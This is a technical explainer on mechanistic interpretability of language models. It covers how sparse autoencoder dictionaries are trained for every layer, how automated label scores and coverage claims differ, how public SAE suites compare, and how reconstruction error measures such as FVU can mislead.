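# Explaining every unit of a language model: sparse autoencoder dictionaries, explanation scores and what they leave out

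## What it means to say that every unit has an explanation

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that uses the numbers inside a neural network to try to work out how it computes its outputs. Much of its work on language models follows one procedure. A small network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE) splits the activity of one layer of a language model into thousands or millions of simple parts. A second language model, the explainer, reads passages on which one part is active and writes a short description of what they have in common. A scorer, also a language model, then uses the description to predict where the same part is active in other text, and the score measures how good the predictions are. Nobody has to inspect each part, so a team can run the procedure over every layer and report that every unit of the model has an explanation.

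The claim that every unit has an explanation can mean several different things. Here, a unit is anything that gets its own explanation, and the subject model is the language model under study.

### Tokens, layers and neurons

Most language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), passes the vector through a stack of layers, and converts the result into a probability for every possible next token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the vector passed from layer to layer the residual stream. Each layer reads the stream and adds its output to it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers.

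A layer has two halves. The attention half moves information from one token's position to another's. The MLP half (for multilayer perceptron) multiplies the stream vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number separately, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers between the two multiplications are the neurons. A common nonlinear function is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

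*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reserves the word "neuron" for axes that the architecture singles out. The nonlinear function in the MLP singles out axes because it acts on each number separately. The coordinates of the residual stream are not neurons in this sense. If we rotated the whole stream, and rotated every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, the model would behave exactly the same, so there is no reason to expect any single coordinate to mean anything.

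### Why neurons make poor units

Neurons would be convenient units to explain because a model has a fixed set of them, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to unrelated inputs. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons and found one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, so an accurate label for it would have to list them all.

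The leading explanation is superposition. A feature is a property of the input that the subject model represents, such as "this text is in Arabic script". The hypothesis is that a model represents each feature as a direction in activation space and has more features than the space has dimensions. The directions must then overlap, so when one feature is present, several others also appear to be slightly present.

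A network can store more features than it has dimensions with little loss when the features are rare. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest case, two on/off features stored in one number as $h = f_1 - f_2$. The number is positive when only the first feature is present and negative when only the second is. The scheme fails only when both are present, because they cancel. If each is present independently with probability $p$, a ReLU decoder recovers a share $1 - p/(1-p)$ of each feature's variance, which is about 99% for $p = 0.01$. A linear decoder never recovers more than 50%, however rare the features are. Elhage, Hume and colleagues saw the same effect in trained networks. Small networks with five features to store in two dimensions kept only the two most important when all five were usually present, and stored more as the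 features became rarer.

Those were toy networks on synthetic data, and polysemantic neurons in a real model don't prove that it uses superposition. If two features are stored along perpendicular directions, each rotated 45 degrees from the neuron axes, both neurons respond to both features even though the directions don't overlap. Bricken and colleagues describe another way polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition. In a simple example, there are four equally common, mutually exclusive contexts, each followed by its own token, and one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron is on for a single context, the average prediction loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it is on for two of them, the loss falls to $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training therefore favours the neuron that responds to two contexts, even though there is nothing for it to be in superposition with.

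### The sparse autoencoder

If features are directions and few of them are present at once, one can try to find the directions by looking for a large set of vectors such that a handful of them add up to each activation. An SAE is an inexpensive way to do this. In the form that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use as their baseline, an encoder turns an activation vector $x$ with $d$ entries into a longer vector $z$ with $n$ entries, and a decoder turns $z$ back into an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the original:

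$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{pre}}$$

Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the entries of $z$, which the ReLU keeps non-negative, times a constant $\lambda$ that the researcher chooses. This term penalizes activity and so pushes most entries to zero. A higher $\lambda$ makes activity sparser but worsens the reconstruction.

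Each entry of $z$ is a latent, and its direction in activation space is the corresponding column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$. The latents of one SAE, with their directions, make up a dictionary. Many papers call the latents "features", which is unfortunate because the word implies that each latent matches a property the subject model represents, which still has to be tested. Shi and colleagues prefer "latent" for this reason.

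A case small enough to do by hand has activations with four entries and a dictionary of eight latents. Let the first four directions be the axes, $d_1 = (1,0,0,0)$ to $d_4 = (0,0,0,1)$, and the other four

- $d_5 = (0.5,\ 0.5,\ 0.5,\ 0.5)$
- $d_6 = (0.5,\ 0.5,\ {-0.5},\ {-0.5})$
- $d_7 = (0.5,\ {-0.5},\ 0.5,\ {-0.5})$
- $d_8 = (0.5,\ {-0.5},\ {-0.5},\ 0.5)$

Let the encoder use the same eight directions, with $b_{\mathrm{pre}} = 0$ and every entry of $b_{\mathrm{enc}}$ equal to $-1.5$. Now take the activation $x = (3,\ 1,\ 1.5,\ 0.5)$. Its products with the eight directions are 3, 1, 1.5, 0.5, 3, 1, 1.5 and 0.5. Subtract 1.5 from each, drop whatever is not positive, and only latents 1 and 5 remain, both at 1.5. The reconstruction and the error are

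$$\hat{x} = 1.5\,d_1 + 1.5\,d_5 = (2.25,\ 0.75,\ 0.75,\ 0.75)$$

$$x - \hat{x} = (0.75,\ 0.25,\ 0.75,\ {-0.25})$$

The squared error is 1.25 and the squared length of $x$ is 12.5, so by this measure the reconstruction misses a tenth of the activation. The usual measure, fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), divides the squared error by the variance of the activations instead. Some of the error comes from the sparsity penalty. Setting both latents to 2 would cut the squared error to 0.5, but with $\lambda = 1.5$ the total loss would rise from 5.75 to 6.5, so training to minimize the loss leads to the worse reconstruction.

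Two latents are active on this token. The average number of active latents per token is the dictionary's L0, the usual measure of its sparsity. A latent that never activates on the text examined is called dead. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not activated in 10 million tokens. By that rule, up to 90% of the latents died in some of their runs without countermeasures. With countermeasures, 7% died in their largest dictionary, which has 16 million latents. *DLM-Scope* (2026), which applies SAEs to diffusion language models, uses a different cut-off. It examines 5 million tokens and drops latents with fewer than an estimated 15 activations, so it would remove a latent that activated ten times in that text, even though Gao and colleagues would not count it as dead.

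When it works, a latent can be much more specific than a neuron. Bricken and colleagues describe a latent that is active on Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which this latent is active and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. The neuron most correlated with it responds to a mixture of non-English languages, so someone reading neuron labels would not have found Arabic there.

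### Four claims in one sentence

"Every unit is explained" may express any of these claims:

1. Each unit has a label.
2. Each label predicts the activity of its unit.
3. The labelled units together account for the layer's activations.
4. The labels account for what the model does.

People move from one claim to the next without noticing, partly because the evidence for each looks like partial evidence for the next. The eight-latent dictionary is enough to show how the claims differ.

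Suppose latent 5 is active only on full stops that close a quotation, but the explainer, after seeing a few examples, labels it "full stops". The other seven latents get labels too, so the first claim holds. But in a text with 1,000 full stops, 20 of which close a quotation, the label predicts 1,000 activations and is right about 20, so the second claim fails. Some real labels fail as badly. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) lists the labels of the first five latents in one of its dictionaries, each with the correlation between predicted and true activity. "Instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" gets 0.55. "Actions performed by a subject or object" gets −0.11, which is worse than no label. The explainer will write something fluent whether or not the label is accurate, so researchers introduced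 scores to audit explanations, as *DECODE* (2026) notes.

If all eight labels predicted their latents exactly on every token, someone could use them to write down $z$ without running the SAE, and then compute $\hat{x}$ from it. They still could not recover $x$, because the error, $(0.75, 0.25, 0.75, -0.25)$, belongs to no latent and so has no label. Improving the labels cannot shrink it. If the subject model used the third coordinate to keep track of open brackets, half of that signal would be in the error. So the second claim can hold while the third fails, and the error can matter a great deal in practice. When Gao and colleagues ran GPT-4 on the reconstructions from their dictionary of 16 million latents, it predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

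Satisfying a later claim does not guarantee that the earlier ones hold. Gao and colleagues point out that a dictionary of unlimited size, with one latent active at a time, could reconstruct every activation perfectly by having a separate latent for practically every point in the space. Such a dictionary would satisfy the third claim but be uninformative.

The third claim can also hold while the fourth fails. Two subject models could be identical up to the layer in question, and each could have a dictionary with zero error and perfect labels, but the later layers of one might use the full-stop direction to make a capital letter more likely while those of the other use it to advance a count of sentences. (OpenAI's researchers gave these two possible roles for a neuron that is active on full stops.) The activations, dictionary, labels and scores would be the same for both models, so a label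 derived only from where a unit is active can't show how the model uses the unit. The model may not use it at all. An SAE trains on activations alone, and Bricken and colleagues warn that its latents could in principle reflect structure in the data that has no bearing on the network's function. They checked the Arabic latent by setting it to zero in the running model, which made the Arabic tokens that followed less likely. This kind of check tests the fourth claim, which no score on activity can do, and labels often do badly on it. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested GPT-4's explanations of neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, and found little to no causal efficacy even for the most confident ones.

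Running the model on the reconstructed activations is also a useful test, but it doesn't establish the fourth claim. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a six-level scale, and they put "the model behaves the same on the reconstruction" two levels below an account that predicts what happens in situations it was not fitted to. A newer method encodes a whole activation as a passage of prose. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) similarly argues that a successful reconstruction shows that the prose contains enough information to recover the activation, but not whether it describes what the activation does.

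### Two kinds of coverage

The first two claims can each be measured as a percentage. Label coverage is the share of units that have an explanation, whatever its quality. Scored coverage is the share of units whose explanation reaches a stated score under a stated protocol. The two can differ widely. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) gives a label to each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, but just over 1,000 of those labels score 0.8 or better. Its label coverage is 100%, and its scored coverage at that threshold is about 0.3%.

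A scored-coverage figure is close to meaningless without its threshold and scoring protocol. It also needs a rule for counting dead latents, which give the explainer no examples to work from. Both percentages leave out the error vector, the part of a layer's activity that the dictionary fails to reconstruct, because it is not a unit. A dictionary that misses half of the layer's activity can therefore still reach 100% on both.

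Making or judging a claim of full coverage takes seven steps, each of which depends on the ones before it. The first is to train a dictionary for every layer, and the second is to measure the error it leaves and examine its contents. The third is to have an explainer write a label for every unit, and the fourth is to score the labels against activity on text that the explainer has not seen. The fifth is to check the scores against controls and repeat runs, since a poor dictionary can still produce respectable scores. The sixth is to test the labels on new kinds of text and by intervening in the running model. The last is to aggregate the results into a figure for a layer or for the whole model.

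## Training a dictionary for every layer

If every layer gets its own SAE, a subject model with 42 layers needs at least 42 SAEs. The trainers must choose where in each layer to attach the SAE, how many latents it has, how many should be active on a token, and which rule selects the active ones. These choices determine what the units are, so two teams could each explain every unit of the same model and have no units in common.

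### Where to attach the SAE

An SAE can be trained on the output of the attention half of a layer, on the output of the MLP half, or on the residual stream after both halves have added to it. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs at all three sites in every layer of the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google (B means billions of parameters). For the attention site, they joined the outputs of the layer's parallel attention heads into one long vector and trained a single SAE on it.

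The residual stream carries everything later layers receive from earlier ones, so an SAE trained on it shows what is available at that depth. However, SAEs on neighboring layers overlap, because much of what the stream holds after layer 20 was already there after layer 19. An SAE on an MLP or attention output covers only what that half-layer adds, so it is more useful for finding where the model computes something.

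Reconstruction errors also harm the model's predictions most in the residual stream. Lieberum and colleagues found this by replacing real activations with SAE reconstructions and running the rest of the model. The SAEs at all three sites missed roughly the same share of the variance, so the size of the errors doesn't explain the difference. They conjecture that each half-layer contributes only a small part of the stream, so even a bad reconstruction of its output is a small error in the whole.

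Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, which introduces a newer suite for the Gemma 3 models, recommends residual-stream SAEs for finding latents connected to a behaviour. The Qwen team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a suite for the open Qwen models, uses only the residual stream. "All layers" means one SAE per layer in the Qwen suite and three per layer in Google's.

### How many latents

The width of an SAE is its number of latents. Papers often give it as an expansion factor, which is the width divided by the number of entries in the activation vector. The Qwen team used a factor of 16 for most models, so a vector with 4,096 entries gets 65,536 latents. The team used factors of up to 64 for mixture-of-experts models, which run only some of their MLP blocks on each token.

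*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), the technical paper for Google's newer suite, notes that SAEs completely miss some features that wider SAEs capture. It also describes feature splitting, where one broad latent in a narrow SAE becomes several more specific latents in a wider one. Its open problems include how much a given width misses and how to measure this easily. There is no obvious width at which to stop, and in practice the choice depends on the budget.

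Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024), in *Group-SAE*, calculate that a single SAE with an expansion factor of 32 on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has about 1.07 billion parameters. One for each of the model's 32 layers comes to about 34 billion parameters, more than four times the size of the model. Wide SAEs may also need more text. Lieberum and colleagues used 4 billion tokens for their narrowest SAEs (16,384 latents), 8 billion for intermediate widths, and 16 billion for those with a million latents. The model card for Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it*, from the newer suite, recommends 64k or 256k latents for general use.

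Widening a dictionary doesn't help if the extra latents are dead. The usual countermeasure, which Gao and colleagues introduced, is an auxiliary loss that trains the dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the live ones, so that their weights still get updated. The Qwen team gives this loss a weight of 1/32 and reports a negligible number of dead latents in almost all of its SAEs.

### How sparse

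A higher L0 reduces the reconstruction error but makes more latents active on each token. On Gemma 3 1B, McDougall and colleagues found that raising the L0 improved the reconstruction without much effect on how well a language model could explain individual latents. This favours a high L0 if the aim is good scores, but raising the L0 from 10 to 100 means that someone who wants to know what the model represents on a particular token has to read 100 labels instead of 10.

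L0 and width together determine how often the average latent is active. With an L0 of 100, the average latent is active on 0.6% of tokens in a dictionary of 16,384 latents and on 0.04% in a dictionary of 262,144, or about 3,800 activations in 10 million tokens. Some latents are active far more often than average, and others far less. Latents that are active very often tend to be slightly harder to explain, so McDougall and colleagues added a penalty on them. A strong version of the penalty removed every latent active on more than 10% of tokens.

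It's safer to check a particular SAE's L0 than to rely on its label. Google DeepMind's announcement defines "small" as 10–20, "medium" as 30–60 and "big" as 90–150, but the model card has a "large" category that runs from 60 to 150. L0 can also vary between layers in a set of SAEs that is nominally uniform. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) picks a dictionary with an L0 of roughly 100 for each layer of Gemma 2 2B, and the values for the first eleven layers range from 70 to 115.

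### Which activation rule

The original design uses a ReLU with an L1 penalty, and the same offset that sets weak latents to zero also shrinks strong ones. In the eight-latent example, the offset of −1.5 set latents 3 and 7 to zero but also cut latents 1 and 5 below their best value of 2. Newer rules separate choosing which latents are active from estimating how active they are.

Write $a = W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}$ for the encoder's output before any rule applies. TopK, the rule that Gao and colleagues use, keeps a fixed number $K$ of latents on every token:

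$$z_i = \begin{cases} a_i & \text{if } a_i \text{ is among the } K \text{ largest entries of } a \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold $\theta_i > 0$, which training adjusts:

$$z_i = \begin{cases} a_i & \text{if } a_i > \theta_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose every offset in the example is −1 instead of −1.5. For $x = (3, 1, 1.5, 0.5)$ the encoder gives $a = (2,\ 0,\ 0.5,\ {-0.5},\ 2,\ 0,\ 0.5,\ {-0.5})$. A plain ReLU would leave four latents active. TopK with $K = 2$, or JumpReLU with every threshold at 1, keeps only latents 1 and 5, both at 2. The same two latents were active with offsets of −1.5, but the squared error falls from 1.25 to 0.5.

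The rules differ on a simpler activation such as $(3,\ 0.4,\ 0.2,\ 0)$, for which $a = (2,\ {-0.6},\ {-0.8},\ {-1},\ 0.8,\ 0.6,\ 0.4,\ 0.2)$. JumpReLU keeps only latent 1. TopK also keeps latent 5, at 0.8, because it always keeps two latents. An explainer looking at latent 5 would then see some tokens on which it is active only to make up the fixed number.

BatchTopK applies the quota to a whole batch rather than to each token. With $K = 100$ and a batch of 4,096 tokens, it keeps the 409,600 largest values wherever they fall, so some tokens get more latents than others. A latent's activity on one token therefore depends on which other tokens are in the batch. McDougall and colleagues describe the usual fix for this problem, which is to choose fixed thresholds after training that reproduce about the same activity. This turns the SAE into a JumpReLU SAE.

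JumpReLU is awkward to train because the number of active latents doesn't change when a threshold moves very slightly, so the exact gradient gives no guidance. Researchers replace it with an approximate gradient, called a straight-through estimator, which they compute from values in a narrow band around the threshold. Lieberum and colleagues minimise the squared error plus $\lambda \lVert z \rVert_0$, where $\lVert z \rVert_0$ is the number of active latents. For the newer suite McDougall and colleagues chose a target $L^\star$ and penalised departures from it:

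$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,\frac{2}{L^\star}\left(\lVert z \rVert_0 - L^\star\right)^2$$

This lets them aim for a particular L0 directly, instead of trying values of $\lambda$ until one produces it.

Matryoshka training changes the loss and can be combined with any of these rules. It arranges the latents in nested groups and trains each group to reconstruct the activation without the latents outside it. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), for instance, the groups are the first eighth of the latents, the first quarter, the first half and the whole dictionary. The early latents have to be broadly useful, and the later ones add detail.

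Matryoshka training is meant to reduce feature absorption, in which a general latent fails to activate on cases that a more specific latent covers. A latent for words beginning with S might be active on "sail" and "sock" but not on "snake", because a separate latent covers snakes. The label "words beginning with S" would then have exceptions, and a list of passages that activate the latent wouldn't show them. Google DeepMind used a version of Matryoshka training, together with JumpReLU, throughout its newer suite of dictionaries.

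Lieberum and colleagues chose JumpReLU because earlier comparisons had found that it gave a slightly better trade-off between sparsity and error. Rajamanoharan, who developed JumpReLU, co-authored both Gemma Scope reports, so some of that evidence comes from the rule's inventors. The Qwen team uses TopK. Width and L0 probably matter more than the choice among the newer rules.

### What the SAE trains on

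The training data is a large set of activation vectors that the subject model produces while it processes text similar to its own training text. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* uses 500 million tokens of such text, Ghilardi and colleagues use 1 billion, and Gemma Scope uses 4 to 16 billion. Something that occurs once in ten million tokens would appear 50 times in the smallest of these samples and 1,600 times in the largest.

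Some positions never reach the SAE. Lieberum and colleagues leave out the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text. The Qwen team filters out extremely large activations, which appear most often on the first token of a sequence. These choices are sensible for stable training, but they mean that later claims to cover "every token" usually have exceptions.

A chat model also differs from the base model it came from. McDougall and colleagues start from the base model's SAEs and train them further on the chat model's own replies to real user prompts. To get latents that the model actually uses, they also give a few SAEs a short extra round of training that rewards preserving the model's predictions as well as its activations.

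Storing the activations is a serious engineering problem. The activations for 8 billion tokens at one site in one layer of Gemma 2 9B take up about 100 tebibytes. Gemma Scope as a whole needed about 20 pebibytes of disk and over 20% as much compute as training GPT-3. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) reports about 110 petabytes of stored data and more than a trillion trained parameters for the newer suite.

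### One SAE for several similar layers

Neighbouring layers have similar residual streams, so they can share an SAE to save money. Ghilardi and colleagues measure the average angle between the activations of each pair of layers on 10 million tokens, then use a clustering algorithm to merge the most similar layers into groups. The researchers pick the smallest number of groups for which the largest angular distance within a group, averaged over the groups, stays below 0.2. They train one SAE per group, taking each training activation from a randomly chosen layer in that group. The last layer differs enough from the others to need its own SAE.

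If producing the activations takes $A$ compute and training one SAE takes $T$, then training a separate SAE for each of $L$ layers takes $A + LT$, and training a shared SAE for each of $G$ groups of layers takes $A + GT$. In tests on three small Pythia models, sharing reduced compute by 42.5% for the 160M model with 6 groups, 53.3% for the 410M model with 9 groups, and 53.7% for the 1B model with 6 groups.

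Grouping layers raised the FVU by about 0.015. The model's prediction loss rises when it runs on the reconstructions, and grouping made that rise about 0.6 percentage points larger. Training a smaller SAE for every layer within the same reduced budget was worse. On Pythia-1B, this raised the prediction loss by 8.1%, compared with 6.4% for the grouped SAEs. Grouping hardly changed the automatic explanation scores, which were measured on 64 latents per SAE.

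These tests used models from one family with at most a billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the savings hold for a 27B model. Sharing also reduces the number of latents that need labels, which may matter more for a large model than the saved training compute. But each latent, and therefore its label, is then used for several layers. Ghilardi and colleagues found that a latent typically activates most strongly at one layer and more weakly at neighbouring ones, so a label that predicts its activations well at the strongest layer may do worse elsewhere in the group. Checking this would require scoring the label at each layer.

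Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeSAE*, train one SAE across layers 3 to 11 of Llama 3.2 1B. For each token, they use gradients to estimate which layer's state matters most for predicting the next token, and pass only that state through the SAE. With 64 active latents, replacing the original activations with the SAE's reconstructions lowered the model's loss by 0.20, whereas an ordinary TopK SAE raised it by 0.10. The comparison is a little unfair because the choice of layer uses the true next token, which the model doesn't have when it makes its prediction. The method also leaves all the other layers unexplained on each token, so it can't cover every layer.

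### Transcoders and dictionaries that span layers

An SAE describes what is present at one place in the model, but not how a layer got from its input to its output. A transcoder aims at the second question. It takes the input $x$ of an MLP and predicts the MLP's output $y$ through a sparse set of latents $z$:

$$\hat{y} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert y - \hat{y} \rVert_2^2$$

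When the attention patterns are held fixed, the direct connections between the latents of two transcoders are linear, so a researcher can calculate how much one latent contributed to another in a later layer. This is why Google DeepMind recommends transcoders for tracing circuits, the chains of latents that lead to a particular output. It adds that 16k latents may be enough for this, because the work can take a lot of computation. It is less clear what the latents are, and *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that many of them are "neurons in disguise".

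Many transcoders now include a skip connection, an extra term $W_{\mathrm{skip}}\,x$ that handles the linear part of the MLP's behaviour. McDougall and colleagues found that it reduces the error at any given L0, and Google DeepMind calls it strictly beneficial. But $W_{\mathrm{skip}}$ is a dense matrix with no latents, so nothing it does gets a label. A transcoder with a skip connection can therefore have a smaller error than one without it and still leave more of the layer's computation unexplained.

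A model may spread one feature over several layers, and separate SAEs then find pieces of it or find it several times. A crosscoder addresses this by training on the activations of several layers joined together, so that one latent can represent the whole feature. In the version McDougall and colleagues use, each latent takes its input from one layer and helps to reconstruct only that layer and later ones. They trained crosscoders on four layers of each Gemma 3 model.

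A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) applies the same idea to transcoders and predicts the MLP outputs of all layers together from the MLP inputs. McDougall and colleagues found that, on a test prompt, a CLT needed fewer latents than single-layer transcoders to account for the same share of the influence on the model's prediction. But a CLT has decoder weights for every pair of layers, so its parameter count grows with the square of the number of layers. McDougall and colleagues trained CLTs only for the two smallest models, 270M and 1B. It is also difficult to decide how many active latents each layer should get. In their experience the number should rise through the network and drop near the end, and *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) develops a method for allocating active latents dynamically.

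### The public suites

Few groups can afford to train dictionaries for every layer of a large model, so most researchers use one of the public suites. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) released 256 SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. The model has 32 layers, and *SteerRM* (2026) describes the suite as having two widths, which makes four dictionaries per layer at each width. The table gives the main all-layer dictionaries of each suite. The last column is the number of layers times dictionaries per layer times width, for a single choice of L0.

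| Suite | Subject model | Layers and sites | Width | L0 | Training tokens | Latents at each width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope (Lieberum and colleagues) | Gemma 2 2B | all 26; attention, MLP, residual | 16k, 65k | several, standard choice near 100 | 4bn, 8bn | 1.3M, 5.1M |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 9B | all 42; attention, MLP, residual | 16k, 131k | several, standard choice near 100 | 4bn, 8bn | 2.1M, 16.5M |
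| Llama Scope (He and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B | all 32; four dictionaries per layer | 32k, 131k | – | – | 4.2M, 16.8M |
| Gemma Scope 2 (McDougall and colleagues) | Gemma 3 270M to 27B | all; attention, MLP, residual | 16k, 262k | about 10 or 100 | – | for 27B, about 3M, 49M |
| *Qwen-Scope* | Qwen3 8B | all 36; residual | 65k | 50 or 100 | – | 2.4M |
| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3.5 27B | all 64; residual | 82k | 50 or 100 | – | 5.2M |
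| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | all 40; residual | 33k, 131k | 50 (33k), 100 (131k) | – | 1.3M, 5.2M |

The figure for Gemma 3 27B assumes 62 layers, because McDougall and colleagues place layer 53 about 85% of the way through the model. They don't state the number of training tokens, and neither does the Qwen team in its account of the training. The Qwen suite covers four more models, and its 14 sets of SAEs have about 37 million latents in total.

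Google DeepMind's suite for Gemma 3 is the fullest, but the SAEs the company recommends for most people (residual-stream SAEs with 262k latents and a medium L0) cover only four layers of each model. The SAEs available for every layer have either a small or a large L0.

SAE coverage is thinner for larger models. Gemma 2 27B has SAEs for three of its 46 layers, on the residual stream only. *Gemma 4 SAEs* (Chanin) provides a Matryoshka SAE with 131k latents for layer 30 of the newer Gemma 4 31B. No suite in the table covers a model with more than 35 billion parameters. Google DeepMind has also deprioritized fundamental SAE research, although it still released the newer suite for others to use.

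Less is public about closed models. Lieberum and colleagues observed in 2024 that work on modern models had normally used a single layer of the residual stream, as did the GPT-4 dictionaries from Gao and colleagues and Anthropic's for Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic has since worked with cross-layer transcoders (CLTs), which span multiple layers. Outsiders can't train a dictionary for a closed model because they don't have its activations. They learn how many layers have dictionaries, how wide the dictionaries are and how many latents are dead only if the company publishes those figures, and they can't check them.

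### How the number of units grows

The number of units is the number of layers times the number of sites per layer times the width. For Gemma 2 9B with the wider of its two all-layer dictionaries, this is

$$42 \times 3 \times 131{,}072 = 16{,}515{,}072$$

which is about 54 times the number of neurons that OpenAI labelled in GPT-2 XL. If every one of those SAEs had a million latents, as Gemma Scope's widest do, the total would be 132 million.

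The same sum over all widths and layers in the main Gemma Scope release gives about 33 million latents, consistent with the "more than 30 million" that Lieberum and colleagues report. They add that many of these probably overlap. They also released each SAE at several sparsity levels, for a total of over 2,000 SAEs. "Every unit of Gemma 2 9B" could therefore mean 0.7 million latents (the residual stream at the narrow width), 16.5 million (all three sites at the wide width), or several times that if every sparsity level is included.

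## Measuring what a dictionary leaves out

Making a dictionary wider shrinks the reconstruction error but doesn't remove it. Researchers measure the remaining error either by comparing its size with that of the activations or by putting the reconstruction back into the subject model and seeing how much worse its predictions get. Both measures are easy to misread, partly because papers use different formulas under the same name.

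### Fraction of variance unexplained

Take a set of tokens $t$ with activations $x_t$, reconstructions $\hat{x}_t$ and mean activation $\bar{x}$. The usual definition of FVU is a ratio of sums:

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\sum_t \lVert x_t - \hat{x}_t \rVert_2^2}{\sum_t \lVert x_t - \bar{x} \rVert_2^2}$$

An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 means the SAE does no better than outputting the mean activation for every token. Many papers report "variance explained" instead, which is 1 minus the FVU.

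Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher at Apollo Research, noticed that two widely used tools, the SAELens library and the SAEBench benchmark, computed something else. They took the ratio for each token separately and then averaged the $N$ ratios:

$$\mathrm{FVU}' = \frac{1}{N}\sum_t \frac{\lVert x_t - \hat{x}_t \rVert_2^2}{\lVert x_t - \bar{x} \rVert_2^2}$$

Suppose a dictionary reconstructs two tokens with a squared error of 1 each, and their squared distances from the mean are 100 and 2. The ratio of sums is 2/102, or 2.0%, while the mean of the ratios for the same errors is (1% + 50%)/2, or 25.5%.

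The second formula gives more weight to tokens near the mean. Heimersheim considers it less principled, and he discovered the difference only after mixing the two definitions in one comparison and getting results that made no sense. For the SAEs he checked, the two values were roughly proportional, but the ratio between them differed between layers 3 and 4 of the same model. Either formula therefore works for ranking dictionaries on one layer, but averaging FVU over layers or combining it with explanation scores requires knowing which formula was used.

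Some researchers instead compute the FVU of each coordinate and average the results. If the 100 and the 2 in the example were the variances of two coordinates instead of the distances of two tokens, this average would also be 25.5%. Gao and colleagues rescale every activation to length 1 before they compute errors, so a token with a very long activation vector counts no more than any other.

Even with an agreed formula for variance explained, it's hard to know what counts as a good value. Heimersheim sorted the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small model, into 4,096 or 16,384 clusters and replaced each activation with the center of its cluster. This amounts to a dictionary with one active latent per token, and it explained 72–87% of the variance in the two layers he tried. SAEs often explain over 90%. He calls this a weekend experiment, says his comparison SAEs may be weak, and doesn't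 count the result as evidence for or against SAEs. But it does mean that explaining 80% of the variance doesn't, by itself, indicate that activations are made of sparse features.

### A few very large activations

Many language models produce enormous activations on a few tokens, often the first token of a text. Later layers use these tokens as attention sinks, which attract attention largely regardless of the text's content. Because the FVU is a ratio of sums, such tokens can dominate it. Suppose that 999 ordinary tokens each have a squared distance from the mean of 100 and a squared error of 30, while one token with an enormous activation has a squared distance of 9.9 million and no error. The FVU is then about 0.3%, even though the dictionary misses 30% of the variance on every ordinary token.

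Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured this effect in ten models, from Pythia-70M to Llama 3.1 70B. They trained TopK SAEs with 64 active latents on the residual stream at the middle layer, using 5 million tokens of Wikipedia text. In these layers, a single direction, the first principal component (PC1), accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance. If $w_1$ is PC1's share of the variance, the total FVU is a weighted average:

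$$\mathrm{FVU} = w_1\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\mathrm{PC1}} + (1 - w_1)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\mathrm{rest}}$$

The SAEs reconstructed PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero and the FVU outside PC1 is about $1/(1-w_1)$ times the reported FVU. For Qwen 2.5 7B, where $w_1$ is 99.89%, that factor is about 890. The dictionary explains 99.96% of the total variance but leaves 33.0% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained.

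Delisle and Tan's dictionaries are small, with only four latents per entry of the activation vector, and were trained on far less text than the public suites. A better dictionary would probably miss less than 33%. The factor of 890, though, depends on the subject model and on which tokens the evaluator includes, and not on the dictionary's quality, provided that the dictionary reconstructs PC1 well.

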